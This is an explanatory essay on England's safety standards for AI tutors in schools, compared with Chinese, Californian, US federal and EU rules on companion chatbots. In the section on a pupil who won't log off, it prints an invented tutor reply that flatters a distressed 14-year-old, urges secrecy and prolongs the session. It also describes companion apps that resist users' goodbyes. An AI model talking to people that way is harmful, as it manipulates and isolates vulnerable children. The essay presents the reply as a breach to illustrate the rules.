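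## England's safety standards for AI products in schools

Singapore limits how many messages a pupil can send to its tutor. England's rules go further and cover even the words a tutor may use about itself. The Department for Education sets them out in *Generative AI* (2026), its product safety standards, which it updated on 19 January 2026. Most of the 13 sections cover topics such as filtering, security and copyright. The four added in January set out in unusual detail how a tutor should treat a pupil, covering cognitive development, emotional and social development, mental health and manipulation.

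### Whom the standards cover

The standards are mainly for companies that develop or supply AI products for schools and colleges, though schools can also use the standards to decide what to buy. When a company builds a tutor on another company's language model, the company that deals with the school is responsible for making sure the whole product complies, even if a problem such as flattery comes from the underlying model.

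The standards are guidance. Chantler-Hicks calls them non-statutory in *AI used in schools should ‘detect signs of learner distress’*, so a supplier faces no penalty just for ignoring them. Some of the standards overlap with binding law. For example, a company that used pupils' personal data for advertising without a lawful basis would break data protection law. Others go beyond it, since a tutoring product that says "I think" breaks no law. The standards also apply only to products that companies offer for use in education, so they don't protect a pupil who uses ChatGPT on her own phone at home.

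The first version, the Department for Education's *Generative AI* (2025), described the outcomes products should achieve and left the methods to developers. Google, Microsoft, Adobe and Amazon Web Services helped develop it, according to a government answer in Parallel Parliament's *Children*. The new sections are much more prescriptive and list phrases to avoid. Slides from the Department for Education's *Generative AI in Education* (2026) show that officials reviewed research and interviewed experts before both versions, and held discussions with more than 1,000 pupils before the second. But the new sections cite no studies, so developers can't tell which rules are based on research and which are precautions.

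### What a tutor may say and remember

The section on emotional and social development aims to prevent harms including emotional dependence. Developers should not create products that imply emotions, consciousness, personhood, agency or identity. A tutor should describe its function, as in "this system generates suggestions from curriculum data", and avoid statements such as "I think". It should have no name, avatar or character that could make it seem like a person, a rule the student companions Tom and Mia would break.

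The department allows an exception for role-play that has a teaching purpose, a time limit and a clear visual frame. A pupil practising French can order lunch from a chatbot playing a waiter who speaks in the first person, as long as the character disappears when the exercise ends. A character that came back the next morning to ask how she had slept would be a companion.

Tutors should also avoid replies that could cut a pupil off from other people. The department's examples are "You can trust me", "No one else will understand" and a request not to mention something to anyone else. "You can trust me" encourages a pupil to lower her guard without giving her a reason, though it looks harmless beside the other two, and good teachers seldom need to say it.

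An AI tutor should not start or pursue conversations about personal or emotionally sensitive subjects, and all its prompts should concern the learning task. It therefore shouldn't ask a pupil "How are things at home?", even if she mentioned her parents' arguments the day before. It may remember what is directly relevant to learning or necessary for monitoring, so it can keep a note that she loses minus signs but shouldn't bring up her parents.

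An AI product should also remind pupils that AI cannot replace human relationships. The department's suggested wording, "Consider asking a classmate or teacher about this", is better than only stating that the tutor is an AI, because it directs the pupil to someone they can talk to.

### Time limits and goodbyes

Products should limit pupils' time by default. At first the product only suggests a break. When a pupil reaches the hard limit, the product ends the session and locks them out until a teacher or administrator resets it. Teachers can override the limit if they record their reasons.

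The standards don't specify how long a pupil should be allowed to use an AI product. There isn't yet enough research to determine a limit, so schools will have to guess. A limit that suits a nine-year-old practising spelling may be too short for a seventeen-year-old writing an essay.

An AI tutor should also not change how it responds when a pupil tries to end the conversation, and it should not keep asking questions without a clear teaching purpose. These rules cover most of the tactics that companion apps use when people say goodbye.

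### Signs of distress

The mental health section requires products to detect signs of distress. These include negative language, a sudden increase in requests for help, mentions of self-harm or depression, spikes in night-time use, phrases such as "no one will help" and repeated refusal to end a session. The product should then respond in proportion, either by directing the pupil to suitable support or by alerting the school's designated safeguarding lead, the member of staff responsible for child protection.

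The tutor's language at that point should be "non-validating and non-pathologising". The tutor should always direct the pupil to human help, such as a teacher, family, friends or a crisis service, and never suggest secrecy. Developers should involve specialists in children's mental health, train their technical staff in child safety and publish their plan for handling a crisis.

### Flattery, guilt and hidden advertising

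The manipulation section applies to products for teachers as well as pupils. It comes closest to a ban on abuse of trust. Products should not:

- flatter, as in "That's a brilliant idea - you should do it!"
- mislead users or show unjustified confidence
- press a pupil to keep up with her peers
- use guilt or fear to motivate her
- threaten her with harm, loss or punishment
- promise rewards beyond small, open ones such as a completion badge
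- prolong use to increase engagement or revenue
- steer users towards paid options with biased wording, or mix teaching with advertising

Whether a practice abuses trust depends partly on the operator's purpose, which outsiders can rarely see, so most of these rules ban the practice whatever its purpose. For example, an AI tutor that tells a pupil it felt sad when she missed a session breaks the rule on guilt, even if the operator only wanted her to pass her exam, and an inspector can check this from the transcript.

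The rules may, however, restrict some ordinary teaching. "Your peers have already completed this task" may be true and useful to a pupil who is falling behind, but the department lists it as pressure to conform. The rules are also unclear about badges. A badge for finishing ten ratio questions should be acceptable, but one for logging in thirty days in a row looks more like a way to prolong use. According to Tes' *Danger of edtech ‘Wild West’ for schools, warns minister* (2026), the government worries about platforms that use such game-like features to increase screen time.

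The cognitive development section sets similar rules for giving answers. By default, a tutor should give hints first, ask the pupil for an attempt and show a full solution only after she has made a genuine one. It should also report how often she asks it to do the work for her. The section lists pasting text into an answer box as one sign of this, so the tutor could wrongly count a pupil who drafts her essays elsewhere.

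### A pupil who won't log off

Suppose a 14-year-old is practising ratios with her school's AI tutor at 11.40 on a Tuesday night. It has twice suggested a break, and each time she has asked for another question. Then she writes that she doesn't want to stop, because the tutor is the only one who understands her.

A reply that breaks the standards might read: "I'm so glad you told me, because I really do understand you. You can trust me, and this can stay between us. I think your friends just don't see how brilliant you are. Stay a bit longer and tell me what happened today."

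Many pupils would see that as kind. A reply that meets the standards might read: "It sounds as if tonight is difficult. This is a computer program for practising maths, and it can't understand you as a person could. Please talk to an adult you trust, tonight if you can, or call Childline free on 0800 1111. If you are in danger, call 999. Your school's safeguarding lead will get an alert about this message but may not see it until morning. Your ratio work is saved, and it's time to stop for now."

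| Rule | Reply that breaks it | Reply that meets it |
|---|---|---|
| No "I" and no implied feelings | "I'm so glad you told me" | "This is a computer program" |
| Nothing that isolates the pupil | "You can trust me", and criticism of her friends | Suggests an adult she trusts |
| No invitation to disclose feelings | Asks what happened today | Asks nothing personal |
| No flattery | Calls her brilliant | Offers no praise |
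| No prolonging of the session | "Stay a bit longer" | Saves her work and stops |
| Human help every time | Mentions none | Gives three sources of help |
| No secrecy, and an alert to the safeguarding lead | "This can stay between us" | Sends the alert and tells her |

The sentence about the alert goes slightly beyond the standards, which require a tutor to explain why it has blocked harmful content but not to tell a pupil that it has reported her distress. Telling her is fairer. The warning about the delay also matters, because if she believed somebody was reading her message at midnight, she might wait for a reply instead of calling Childline.

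The standards don't explain what should happen when a pupil reaches a time limit during a crisis. They list refusing to end a session and working late at night as signs of distress, and a pupil who does both is likely to reach the hard time limit. The system would then lock her out just when her behaviour suggested she was in trouble, with no teacher awake to reset it. The standards also leave schools and suppliers to agree how quickly high-risk alerts must arrive. A careful developer would close the maths exercise but keep the helpline numbers on the screen, and would still pass on anything the pupil typed about being in danger.

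### Which rules rest on evidence

Research supports some of these rules much better than others, and most of the relevant experiments tested adults.

| Rule | Evidence for it | Still untested |
|---|---|---|
| Let pupils leave | Replies that resisted a goodbye kept adults chatting longer, partly through curiosity and anger | The effect on children |
| Hints before answers | Turkish students with an ordinary chatbot did worse in exams than those without AI | How much effort to demand before showing a solution |
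| No claimed feelings | Children aged 11 to 15 felt closer to a chatbot that claimed to care | Whether that closeness becomes dependence |
| No flattery | Adults with a flattering chatbot found dealing with people less satisfying | The effect on pupils |
| Time limits | Heavier users report more dependence | Whether limiting use reduces it |
| Alerts about emotional reliance | Software can recognise many of the signs in adults' conversations | Whether alerts lead to useful help |
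| No "I", no personal names | Adolescents felt closer to a chatbot that said "I", but it also differed in other ways | Whether either rule makes pupils less dependent |

In a speech that Chantler-Hicks quotes, the education secretary, Bridget Phillipson, said research confirms that human-like AI can foster "unhealthy levels of trust and disclosure" in children. The experiment with 284 adolescents supports part of this, since they trusted the friendlier chatbot a little more. But it didn't measure whether the extra trust was unhealthy or led them to confide more.

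Some rules are worth keeping even without evidence that they work. Banning "You shouldn't mention this to anyone else" doesn't require a trial, because the phrase is useful to an abuser but not to an honest tutor. The ban on "I" does need evidence, because it also affects thousands of ordinary sentences about topics such as fractions and French verbs.

### Does banning "I" make a tutor worse?

Avoiding "I" probably loses little in most mathematics teaching. A teacher demonstrating a method might say "I'd subtract 5 from both sides first", but an AI tutor can say "First, subtract 5 from both sides" without losing any of the explanation. The plain chatbot in the experiment with adolescents avoided "I", and the adolescents who used it still found it helpful.

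"I think" also expresses uncertainty. A tutor that dropped the phrase without replacing it would sound more certain, which could encourage pupils to trust its mistakes and would conflict with the rule against unjustified confidence. Developers who remove the pronoun therefore need to express the doubt another way, as in "This date may be wrong, so check it in your textbook."

Small children could lose more from these rules, because they seemed to learn words better from a robot with an expressive voice. The standards allow a character for role-play but not for a whole year of lessons. A developer who thinks a friendly character helps six-year-olds to read could test the same lessons with and without one, and measure both reading and attachment. Until someone runs that test, the ban on "I" and on names is partly a guess about which features make children dependent. The ban on claiming feelings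 is better justified, because those claims are false.

### Can a tutor notice distress without discussing it?

An AI tutor can follow the rule against personal conversation and still meet its duty to detect distress by looking for signs of it in what pupils volunteer, without asking for more. If a pupil writes that nobody at school likes her, the tutor can alert the safeguarding lead and suggest people who could help her, but it should not ask who has been unkind.

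A teacher would probably ask the pupil what was wrong. The pupil's answer might show whether she had quarrelled with a friend that afternoon or had endured months of bullying. Without it, the safeguarding lead gets an alert with little information, so the rule works only if a person follows up soon. The rule may also drive some pupils away. Most of the young people in RAND's survey who sought mental-health advice from chatbots had told nobody. A pupil like that, given a list of adults, may open ChatGPT instead, where no safeguarding lead receives an alert.

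False alarms are another difficulty. A pupil writing about Ophelia's death will mention suicide, and a pupil with a mock exam the next day may work late. Suppose that 20 of a school's 1,000 pupils are in serious distress, and that an AI tutor flags 90% of them and wrongly flags 5% of the others. The safeguarding lead receives 18 correct alerts and 49 false ones, so only about a quarter of the alerts are correct. The standards help a little by requiring filters to take context into account and by telling developers to look for patterns and repeated disclosures. This approach fits the finding by Nguyen and colleagues that most conversations with a warning sign showed no visible harm.

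### Is "non-validating" language kind?

The department doesn't define "non-validating". It could mean that a tutor shouldn't confirm a pupil's harmful beliefs, such as that her friends secretly hate her or that only the tutor understands her. That is sound advice, because a chatbot that agrees with everything can strengthen such beliefs.

It could also mean that a tutor shouldn't acknowledge her feelings at all. Counsellors often use "validation" to mean telling someone that a feeling makes sense, without necessarily agreeing with what the person has concluded from it. On this stricter reading, a tutor might break the standards by saying "It sounds as if tonight is difficult", or by telling a pupil that it is natural to feel left out when her group ignores her ideas. A lonely 14-year-old who was given only a phone number could reasonably feel that the tutor had brushed her off, and be less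 willing to call it.

The department should say that it means the first reading. The same rule calls for "supportive" language, and it is hard to support someone without acknowledging that she is upset. "Non-pathologising" is clearer. It means that an AI tutor shouldn't tell a pupil she sounds depressed, since it can't diagnose her and she may believe it.

### Monitoring and privacy

To enforce the emotional rules, a product has to monitor pupils closely. It should record what pupils type and what the tutor replies, measure how long they use it, and note when they share feelings or family circumstances. Teachers should receive reports that show each pupil's level of personal and emotional engagement, but not what the pupil wrote. Suppliers should store as little of this data as they can, let only authorised staff see it, and use it for no other purpose.

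A dashboard can reveal private things about a pupil even if it leaves out what they wrote. If it shows that a boy has suddenly begun writing about "relationships" every evening, his form tutor may ask him or his parents about it. If he was working out whether he is gay, the label alone could expose him. A teacher who sees only a label can also misread it, and can't check without asking.

Baier's test is whether trust would survive if the pupil knew what the other side was relying on. Secret monitoring would fail this test, but open monitoring might pass. The standards refer to the Information Commissioner's code for children's data, under which a service should clearly tell children when it is tracking them. But a pupil who knows that the tutor reports her feelings may stop mentioning them. That would reduce her attachment to the tutor, as the department wants, but would also hide some of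 the distress the department hopes to find. It is not known how many pupils would go quiet and how many would use the tutor as a discreet way to ask for help.

Schools could limit the damage by separating reports on schoolwork from reports on personal disclosures. A maths teacher has good reason to know that a pupil spent three hours on ratios and asked for every answer, but only the safeguarding lead needs to know that she wrote about her family, and only if there is cause for concern. The standards call for reports on every learner and do not say when schools should delete them, so a cautious school would have to ask its supplier to separate the reports and set a deletion date.

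### What pupils told the government

Connected by Data, an organisation that campaigns for the public to have a say in how data is used, ran the pupil discussions with the department. Davies's *Generative AI in Education* reports that more than 1,000 pupils in Years 6 to 13 (aged roughly 10 to 18) took part between 1 November and 15 December 2025, from 23 schools and other settings in England. In more than 50 workshops of one or two hours, they learned about AI, compared kinds of tools and responded to statements on Pol.is, an online platform for large group discussions. The organisers wrote the first ten statements with the department, and pupils added more.

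Most groups agreed that AI tutors should never be able to talk with pupils about personal issues such as friendships or family problems. Pupils also opposed tools that pretend to have feelings, although some thought light encouragement could help. Some suggested daily time limits, and others wanted tools that express uncertainty or don't give direct answers. Nearly everyone supported official checks before schools use a tool, even if that means waiting longer for the newest models.

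These views closely match the new rules, and Davies later called them a powerful mandate. But the workshops may have missed some pupils' views, because the published results count groups, and a pupil who confides in a chatbot every night is unlikely to defend the habit in front of classmates. The workshops also ended five weeks before the standards came out, after officials had done much of their other research, so they may have done more to confirm some rules than to shape them.

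Monitoring had much weaker support. Most groups opposed loose limits on the data that educational AI can use, and some pupils feared that personalised learning would make them feel judged. Many may not have understood which data was at stake, because the organisers saw pupils take "personal data" to mean names and addresses, not past work or marks. Some of the youngest liked AI because it "can't get mad at you", and they might like it less if they knew it could report them to someone who can get mad.

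### Suppliers, schools and a certificate

Several suppliers responded quickly. Teachmate (2026), whose platform serves more than 380,000 educators, published a table explaining how it meets each standard. Its chief executive and chief technology officer had also helped the department develop the standards. But Teachmate describes its platform as a tool for teachers, so schools can learn little from its compliance about how hard it is for a tutor that talks to children to meet the emotional rules.

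Third Space Learning's *DfE Generative AI Product Safety Standards* is more relevant because the company sells a spoken maths tutor. This guide for schools accepts that the new risks are "sharpest when generative AI speaks straight to a child". The tutor's name, Skye, is also a girl's name, so an inspector would have to decide whether it gives an impression of personhood. Another supplier, RM Technology (2026), offered to help schools audit their existing tools, and it may also profit from that service.

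In *Student Voice and the EdTech Product Safety Expectations*, Davies suspected that many tools already in schools would not meet the new standards, because their developers had built them on models tuned to flatter users and give fast answers. Writing a system instruction to avoid "I" is much easier than getting a model to follow it through an hour of conversation with an unhappy teenager.

Schools and teachers have complained more about government guidance in general than about these standards. *Schools 'desperate' for clearer AI guidance* (Jordan, 2026) covers criticism by prominent figures in education at a parliamentary committee hearing in September. *Talk to us before rolling out AI tools, tutors tell DfE* (Kenney, 2026) reports that in June tutors had asked the government to consult them before it introduced AI tutoring for disadvantaged pupils, because they feared the tools would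 lack human oversight. Their concern is relevant to the standards because they depend on an adult reading the alert at almost every difficult point.

The department has since tried to clarify the rules by working with the University of Oxford to collect imagined examples of products that comply, fail or fall in between, for an online guide due in November. *Call for Submissions*, from AIEOU, the university's group on AI in education, excluded reviews of real products. Oxford Education Deanery's *Exploring DfE Generative AI Product Safety Standards with AIEOU* (2026) advertised a related workshop for sixth-form students and teachers in Oxfordshire to discuss what the standards mean in practice. The examples could settle what "non-validating" means, but because the products are invented, they can't show whether any tutor on sale complies.

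Campaigners want enforceable rules. 5Rights Foundation's *UK government declines to introduce EdTech standards as classroom tech expands unchecked* criticised ministers for rejecting amendments to a schools bill that would have set clear standards for classroom technology. At the time, the government would commit only to "consider consulting" on certification, but it opened the consultation on 10 November 2026. Lucas's *Ed tech certification scheme* (2026) reports that the Department for Education would run the scheme itself and might legally require companies to join if too few did so voluntarily. According to Tes' *DfE sets out edtech safety standards* (2026), the proposals cover AI tutoring tools and would require companies to minimise the risk of "emotional or developmental harm".

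A week later, Tes' *AI chatbots should not be used in schools, says minister* (2026) reported that Paul Waugh, the minister responsible for AI in education, had taken a much blunter position. The department's proposals would certify some chatbot tutors, so Waugh can hardly have meant all of them. But a head teacher who read only the headline might well wonder whether the school's tutor was still allowed.

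As of early December 2026, the January standards are still in force as guidance, and the public evidence of compliance comes mainly from suppliers' own statements. The value of a certificate will depend on what the department checks. The EDDS Institute, which has audited ten educational technology platforms, told Parliament that existing approaches rely on documents and do not test whether systems operate safely in real conditions. A better test of an AI tutor would be for an inspector to log in with a school account, work on ratio problems for an hour, and then send a late-night message telling the tutor it is the only one who understands. The inspector could read the reply and check whether and when the alert reached the safeguarding lead.

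## China's rules for human-like AI and other attempts to separate companions from tutors

England's standards apply to products that companies sell to schools. China instead wrote rules for companion chatbots and exempted education as long as the teaching involves no continuing emotional relationship. A tutoring chatbot that forms such a relationship with a learner can therefore fall under the companion rules. Lawmakers in the United States and the European Union distinguish companions from tutors in other ways.

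### What China's Interim Measures require

The Cyberspace Administration of China, the national internet regulator, issued the Interim Measures with four other government bodies on 10 April 2026, and they took effect on 15 July. American events helped to prompt them. Carnegie Endowment (2026) reports that Chinese policy circles often discussed a lawsuit over Character.AI, and that a standards body added dependence on human-like AI to its list of risks in September 2025. Officials also had a survey of more than 8,500 Chinese minors, in which over 20% said that AI was the only company they wanted to talk to, according to Xinhua's *China introduces rules to rein in AI companion bots* (2026). Some of those children may have been describing a passing mood rather than lasting dependence.

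A law firm's complete Japanese translation, City-Yuwa's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), sets out the main duties of companies that provide these services:

- **Dependence:** they must not cater to users excessively and induce emotional dependence or addiction, or make it a goal of the service to replace users' social lives.
- **Minors:** they must not offer minors virtual relatives, virtual partners or other virtual intimate relationships. Children under 14 need a guardian's consent for any other human-like service.
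- **Parents:** they must build a mode for minors with time limits, in which parents can receive safety alerts, block particular characters and restrict spending.
- **Reminders:** they must tell users that they are dealing with an AI, and remind them of the time after every two hours of continuous use. A user who shows signs of dependence must also get a prominent notice, such as a pop-up.
- **Leaving:** when a user asks to stop, they must end the service promptly and must not hold her there by continuing the conversation.
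- **Emergencies:** if a user is clearly at risk of suicide or self-harm, they must step in and contact her guardian or emergency contact.

The rule on leaving would ban most of the manipulative replies in the audit of companion apps, and it protects adults as well as children. The two-hour reminder also applies to everyone. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) lists the reminder among the duties that begin when a user seems dependent, but the full text of the rules has no such condition.

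Translations of the ban on dependence differ. The English version quoted in China Daily's *Boundaries set for AI companionship* (2026) says a service must not "over-cater to users", make them dependent or addicted, or damage their relationships with other people. The last "or" suggests that excessive flattery alone breaks the rule. City-Yuwa's version seems to describe a sequence in which flattery leads to dependence and damages the user's relationships. On that reading, a regulator would have to show that a user's relationships had suffered, which is much harder to prove than that a chatbot overpraises students' essays.

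The power to shut down a service is a greater threat to companies than the fines, which are small. Where no other law sets a penalty, the authorities can issue a warning, order a correction and suspend new registrations. If a company refuses to comply or the case is serious, they can shut the service down and add a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan (about $1,500 to $15,000). The fine is 100,000 to 200,000 yuan if the breach has harmed somebody's life or health. Just Security's *China’s First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line* reports that ByteDance's chatbot, Doubao, had roughly 345 million monthly users in March 2026, so the largest fine would cost the company less than a hundredth of a cent per user.

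### When a homework app becomes a companion

The Measures cover services that imitate a person's personality, way of thinking and style of communication, and that offer continuing emotional interaction such as care, companionship or support. They exempt customer service, question answering, work assistants, education and scientific research, but only where these involve no continuing emotional interaction. Xinhua's report omits that condition when it lists education among the "task-oriented" uses that the rules exclude, so a company that read only the report might think that calling its product a study app was enough to exempt it.

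Suppose a company sells a homework app to the parents of 12-year-olds. The first version checks equations and gives hints, so the Measures don't cover it. The company then adds Momo, a character drawn as a slightly older pupil, who cheers when a child finishes a problem and remembers that the child tends to drop minus signs. Momo has a personality, but cheering and remembering algebra mistakes hardly amount to an emotional relationship, so the app is probably still exempt.

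In the third version, Momo asks every afternoon how school was. The pupil says that her best friend sat with somebody else at lunch, and the next day Momo asks whether they have made up. Momo is now offering ongoing care, as a friend would. This very probably makes the app a human-like interaction service, even though the company still sells it for homework and the pupil spends most of each session on fractions.

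The company would then have several new obligations. Adding such a feature triggers a safety assessment, which the company must submit to the provincial internet regulator. Because the pupil is under 14, the company needs a parent's consent. It must let her copy or delete her chats, and it needs separate consent before it trains a model on sensitive details such as her health. Momo must also let her leave the chat when she says she is going.

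The assessment covers eight areas, including training data, users' ages and the handling of complaints. Just Security points out that emotional dependence is not one of them and would show up only indirectly, for instance in data on how long people use the service. The company could therefore file a complete report without asking any pupils how they would feel if Momo disappeared.

If the company presents Momo as the pupil's big sister, the character is a virtual relative, and a parent's consent cannot make it lawful. The rule is less clear for a best friend, because the Measures list relatives and partners as examples of intimate relationships but do not mention friends.

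The company could avoid the Measures by making Momo forget the pupil's day, without removing anything that helps teach fractions. But the pupil would then lose their protections. A tutor the Measures don't cover has no duty under them to remind her of the time or to stop when she says goodbye. It could tell her every night that it had one more trick that might save her grade. China's general rules on generative AI would still apply, but they weren't written to address emotional dependence.

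The same thing can happen with a chatbot that wasn't designed to be like Momo. A pupil may tell a plain tutor about her lunch without being asked, get a kind answer, and come back with more the next evening. China Daily describes Zhang Dian, a 23-year-old doctoral student who uses AI as a study assistant and also confides worries that he has never shown to family or friends. He is happy to spend more than ten hours a day with it. The Measures concern what a service provides, not what a user wants from it, but a chatbot that answers him kindly every day is providing support. The Measures don't specify how many days or messages make support "continuing".

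Dong and Wang (2026), in *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, criticise the definitions and propose combining a general test with a list of examples. A list could easily settle Momo's case, but it would help less with Zhang's, because his assistant is a confidant mostly through the way he uses it. Dong and Wang would also give different duties to companies that provide a service directly and those that provide it indirectly, which would matter if the homework company had built Momo on another firm's model. Finally, they propose considering users' mental state as well as their age when deciding who needs extra protection.

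### The first months of enforcement

The largest companies acted before any regulator publicly forced them to. Tencent closed the user-made characters on its Yuanbao chatbot on 30 June. Stanciuc (2026), in *China's AI companion rules force Doubao, Qwen shutdowns*, reported on 5 July that ByteDance and Alibaba were withdrawing theirs too. All three left their general assistants running. Just Security thinks the companies were resolving the unclear definition themselves by removing the characters that existed purely for companionship and treating everything else as a tool.

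Users had about ten days' notice. Some had modelled characters on dead relatives, and others had talked to the same character every day for two years. Some parents were relieved, but one user told Fortune (2026) that she felt as if she and her companion had been "forced to be separated by our parents". The Measures require companies to announce a closure in advance but set no minimum notice period, so the rule does little to prevent the distress that researchers have recorded after earlier shutdowns.

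ByteDance sent Doubao's users to Maoxiang, a companion app it also owns. A Beijing Daily investigation, cited by Just Security, found that Maoxiang's mode for minors leaves only four characters: a physics teacher, a homework helper, an English teacher and a tutor in classical Chinese. ByteDance evidently regards tutors as the safe kind of character. Whether they are safe depends less on their job titles than on how they respond when a pupil brings up something outside the subject, such as her lunch.

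Getting minors into that mode is another problem. Under Maoxiang's privacy policy of 15 July, the app "may" require proof of age, but otherwise the user or a guardian has to switch the mode on. China's national identity system should make age checks easier than in most countries, but a child can register with an adult's number. Many smaller companion apps also kept running after the deadline, so some users may have moved to companies that are slower to comply.

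Local regulators had begun acting against companion apps earlier. Shanghai's internet regulator summoned the operator of one, Zhumengdao, in June 2025, according to Sixth Tone's *China Bans AI Romantic Partners, Virtual Relatives for Minors* (2026). The regulator also removed more than 14,000 user-built companion chatbots in a campaign against "chaos in AI applications", according to its own figures, quoted on Kieran Maynard's personal blog. The figures do not show how many of these chatbots, if any, broke the new Measures, and none of these accounts mentions a fine under the Measures. The main effect so far has come from large companies deciding to be cautious.

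### California and the federal bills

The United States has no national law like China's, but a California statute, SB 243, has applied since January 2026. It defines a companion chatbot as one that can give adaptive, human-like responses, meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations. The law exempts some uses, such as customer service and certain video-game characters, but has no general exemption for education, so Momo would very likely count as a companion chatbot.

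SB 243 requires less of companies than China's Measures do. Companies must disclose that the chatbot is an AI if a reasonable person might be misled, and keep a protocol for users who mention suicide. If a company knows that a user is a minor, it must also remind her every three hours to take a break, and take steps to keep sexual material from her. A company that met all these duties could still design Momo to make her feel guilty for leaving. But anyone injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation, which could cost a large company far more than a Chinese fine.

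Xin (2026) compares China's draft with the laws in California and New York in *价值嵌入与程序防御*. Xin finds that the American laws let adults decide what kind of relationship they want with an AI and intervene mainly to prevent suicide and self-harm. The Chinese draft treats users as vulnerable within such relationships and tries to protect their ties to other people. The contrast fits adults better than children, whom both countries protect more closely.

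It will also fit less well from January 2027, when laws take effect in Oregon and Washington. Just Security reports that these laws restrict specific manipulative tactics for minors, including reward loops and messages that simulate abandonment. A rule against specific messages is much easier to enforce than a general ban on inducing dependence.

The proposed federal GUARD Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in October 2025, goes further than any of these for children. As introduced, it would require companies to verify users' ages and would bar minors from AI companions, which it defines as chatbots designed to encourage simulated friendship, emotional interaction or therapy. Momo was designed to do that, so a 12-year-old could not use the character even with her parents' permission. The bill would not cover a chatbot that could answer only within a narrow purpose,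 such as solving equations.

The GUARD Act is one of several competing proposals. The SAFE KIDS Act, which senators presented in June, addresses children's reliance on chatbots for emotional support, according to Ripon Advance's *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis* (2026). Another bill, introduced in July, would require parental safeguards and forbid romantic interactions with children, according to News 12's *Sens. Kim, Husted introduce bipartisan bill to regulate AI companion chatbots* (2026).

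The House of Representatives passed a wider package on children's online safety at the end of June, but PYMNTS's *House Passes Bipartisan Children's Online Safety Package, but Senate Divide Clouds Prospects* (2026) described its future as unclear. On 5 August, a Senate committee advanced four proposals on addictive design and chatbots. Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel* reports that several senators had called the House package "toothless". The two chambers still had to settle their differences, according to Hagen's *Senate panel approves Blumenthal's Kids Online Safety Act* (2026). By then, Congress had enacted neither the GUARD Act nor any other law on companion chatbots.

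### Reading a pupil's emotions in Europe

The European Union's AI Act instead distinguishes systems by where they operate and what data they use. Since February 2025 it has banned AI that infers people's emotions in schools and workplaces, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban applies in schools even if a company calls its product a tutor.

Whether the ban covers text chatbots is open to interpretation. The Act defines an emotion recognition system as one that uses biometric data, such as a face or a voice. But the ban itself refers only to inferring emotions, so a cautious lawyer might think it covered typed words too. The European Commission's guidelines of February 2025 take the narrower view that the ban covers inferring emotions from how somebody types, such as the rhythm of their keystrokes, but not from what they write. The guidelines do not bind the courts, which could decide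 otherwise.

On the Commission's reading, a school may not use a spoken tutor that detects frustration in a pupil's voice and slows down, but it may use a text tutor that does the same after she types "I hate this, I'm so stupid". Both tutors make the same inference, which could help her or help a company keep her online. The guidelines also ban a language app that reads emotions from the voice if a school requires its students to use it, but not if someone chooses it for use outside school.

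The ban also covers only inferring emotions, so it wouldn't stop a tutor from telling pupils it loves them. Other parts of the Act forbid manipulative techniques and exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, but only where these cause significant harm or are reasonably likely to. Few companies would expect a tutor's daily question about lunch to cause that much harm.

The table compares how these rules would treat the version of Momo that asks a 12-year-old about her day.

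| Rule | What brings a product under it | Effect on Momo |
|---|---|---|
| China's Interim Measures | Continuing emotional interaction in a human-like style | Allowed with a parent's consent, a mode for minors and a safety assessment |
| California's SB 243 | The ability to meet social needs and sustain a relationship | Allowed with a suicide protocol, and with break reminders if the company knows she is a minor |
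| GUARD Act, as introduced | A design that encourages simulated friendship or emotional interaction | Banned for all minors |
| EU ban on inferring emotions | Inferring emotions from biometric data in a school or workplace | No effect if Momo reads only typed words; banned in schools if it reads emotion from her voice |

### Should rules follow a product's purpose or its behaviour?

Virginia's Joint Commission on Technology and Science (JCOTS), which advises the state's legislature, studied the question after lawmakers sent it two chatbot bills. Its August report, *AI Chatbots* (2026), concludes that it is "not meaningful from a policy standpoint" to separate AI companions from chatbots that people happen to use for companionship. The report argues that the risks come from the underlying technology and from design features, whether a company sells the product as an assistant, a companion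 or a tutor. The features it lists are sycophancy, human-like design, prolonging conversations and making it hard to disengage.

There is good support for this view. The study of Reddit users with AI partners found that people also form romantic bonds with general-purpose chatbots. And if tutors were exempt whatever they did, a company could avoid the rules by renaming its companion a study buddy and adding a few math exercises.

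But the commission also acknowledges that there is little population-level evidence that design features cause emotional harm. This weakens its own argument, because without such evidence it cannot show that the type of product makes no difference. The documented cases it reviewed mostly involved people who had turned to a chatbot for romance, intimacy or mental-health support, which is consistent with harm coming from either the chatbot's design or what people were looking for.

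JCOTS recommends legislation anyway, because it thinks lawmakers waited too long for proof about social media. The law would target design features, require companies to disclose how their products perform, and provide for a later review of its effects. This seems sensible when the evidence is weak, since the companies hold much of the data that would strengthen it.

State lawmakers have sometimes drawn their lines for other reasons. By the end of July 2026, 16 states had passed chatbot laws that year, out of almost 100 bills. JCOTS reports that several states concentrated on minors because a White House order discouraging state AI laws made an exception for child safety. The line at 18 therefore partly reflects what states thought the order would allow.

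Rules based on a chatbot's purpose have an advantage over rules based on its behaviour because purpose is easier to certify. A company knows before launch what its product is for, and a school or an app store can check it. A chatbot's replies vary, and even its developers cannot predict each one, so a regulator who tests a tutor for an hour may miss what it later tells an unhappy pupil.

Behaviour-based rules can also require more surveillance. To show a pop-up to users who seem dependent, a company has to look for signs of dependence in what they write. That may be reasonable for an app that invites people to confide in it, but it would be hard to justify for one that helps with equations. In the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance's interview *Using Institutional Safeguards to Prevent the Risks of Artificial Intimacy* (2026), Xin calls the balance between users' autonomy and their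 protection a key question that regulators will have to keep answering in practice.

Whether a chatbot abuses someone's trust also depends on its purpose. An adult who subscribes to a companion and hears that it has been thinking about her is getting roughly what she paid for, even if the claim is false, but a pupil who hears the same from her algebra tutor signed up to learn algebra. This is a reason to set stricter limits on emotional behaviour for tutors than for companions, as England does. China's Measures do the reverse, since fewer duties apply to a product sold for education until it starts to act like a companion.

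The two approaches can be combined, because some duties are more burdensome than others. Letting users leave at once requires no monitoring and does not hinder an honest tutor, so there is little reason to exempt any chatbot from this duty, whatever its purpose. Safety assessments and checks for dependence are expensive or intrusive, so it makes more sense to reserve them for products that invite emotional conversation, including homework apps that make small talk with pupils, for example about lunch.
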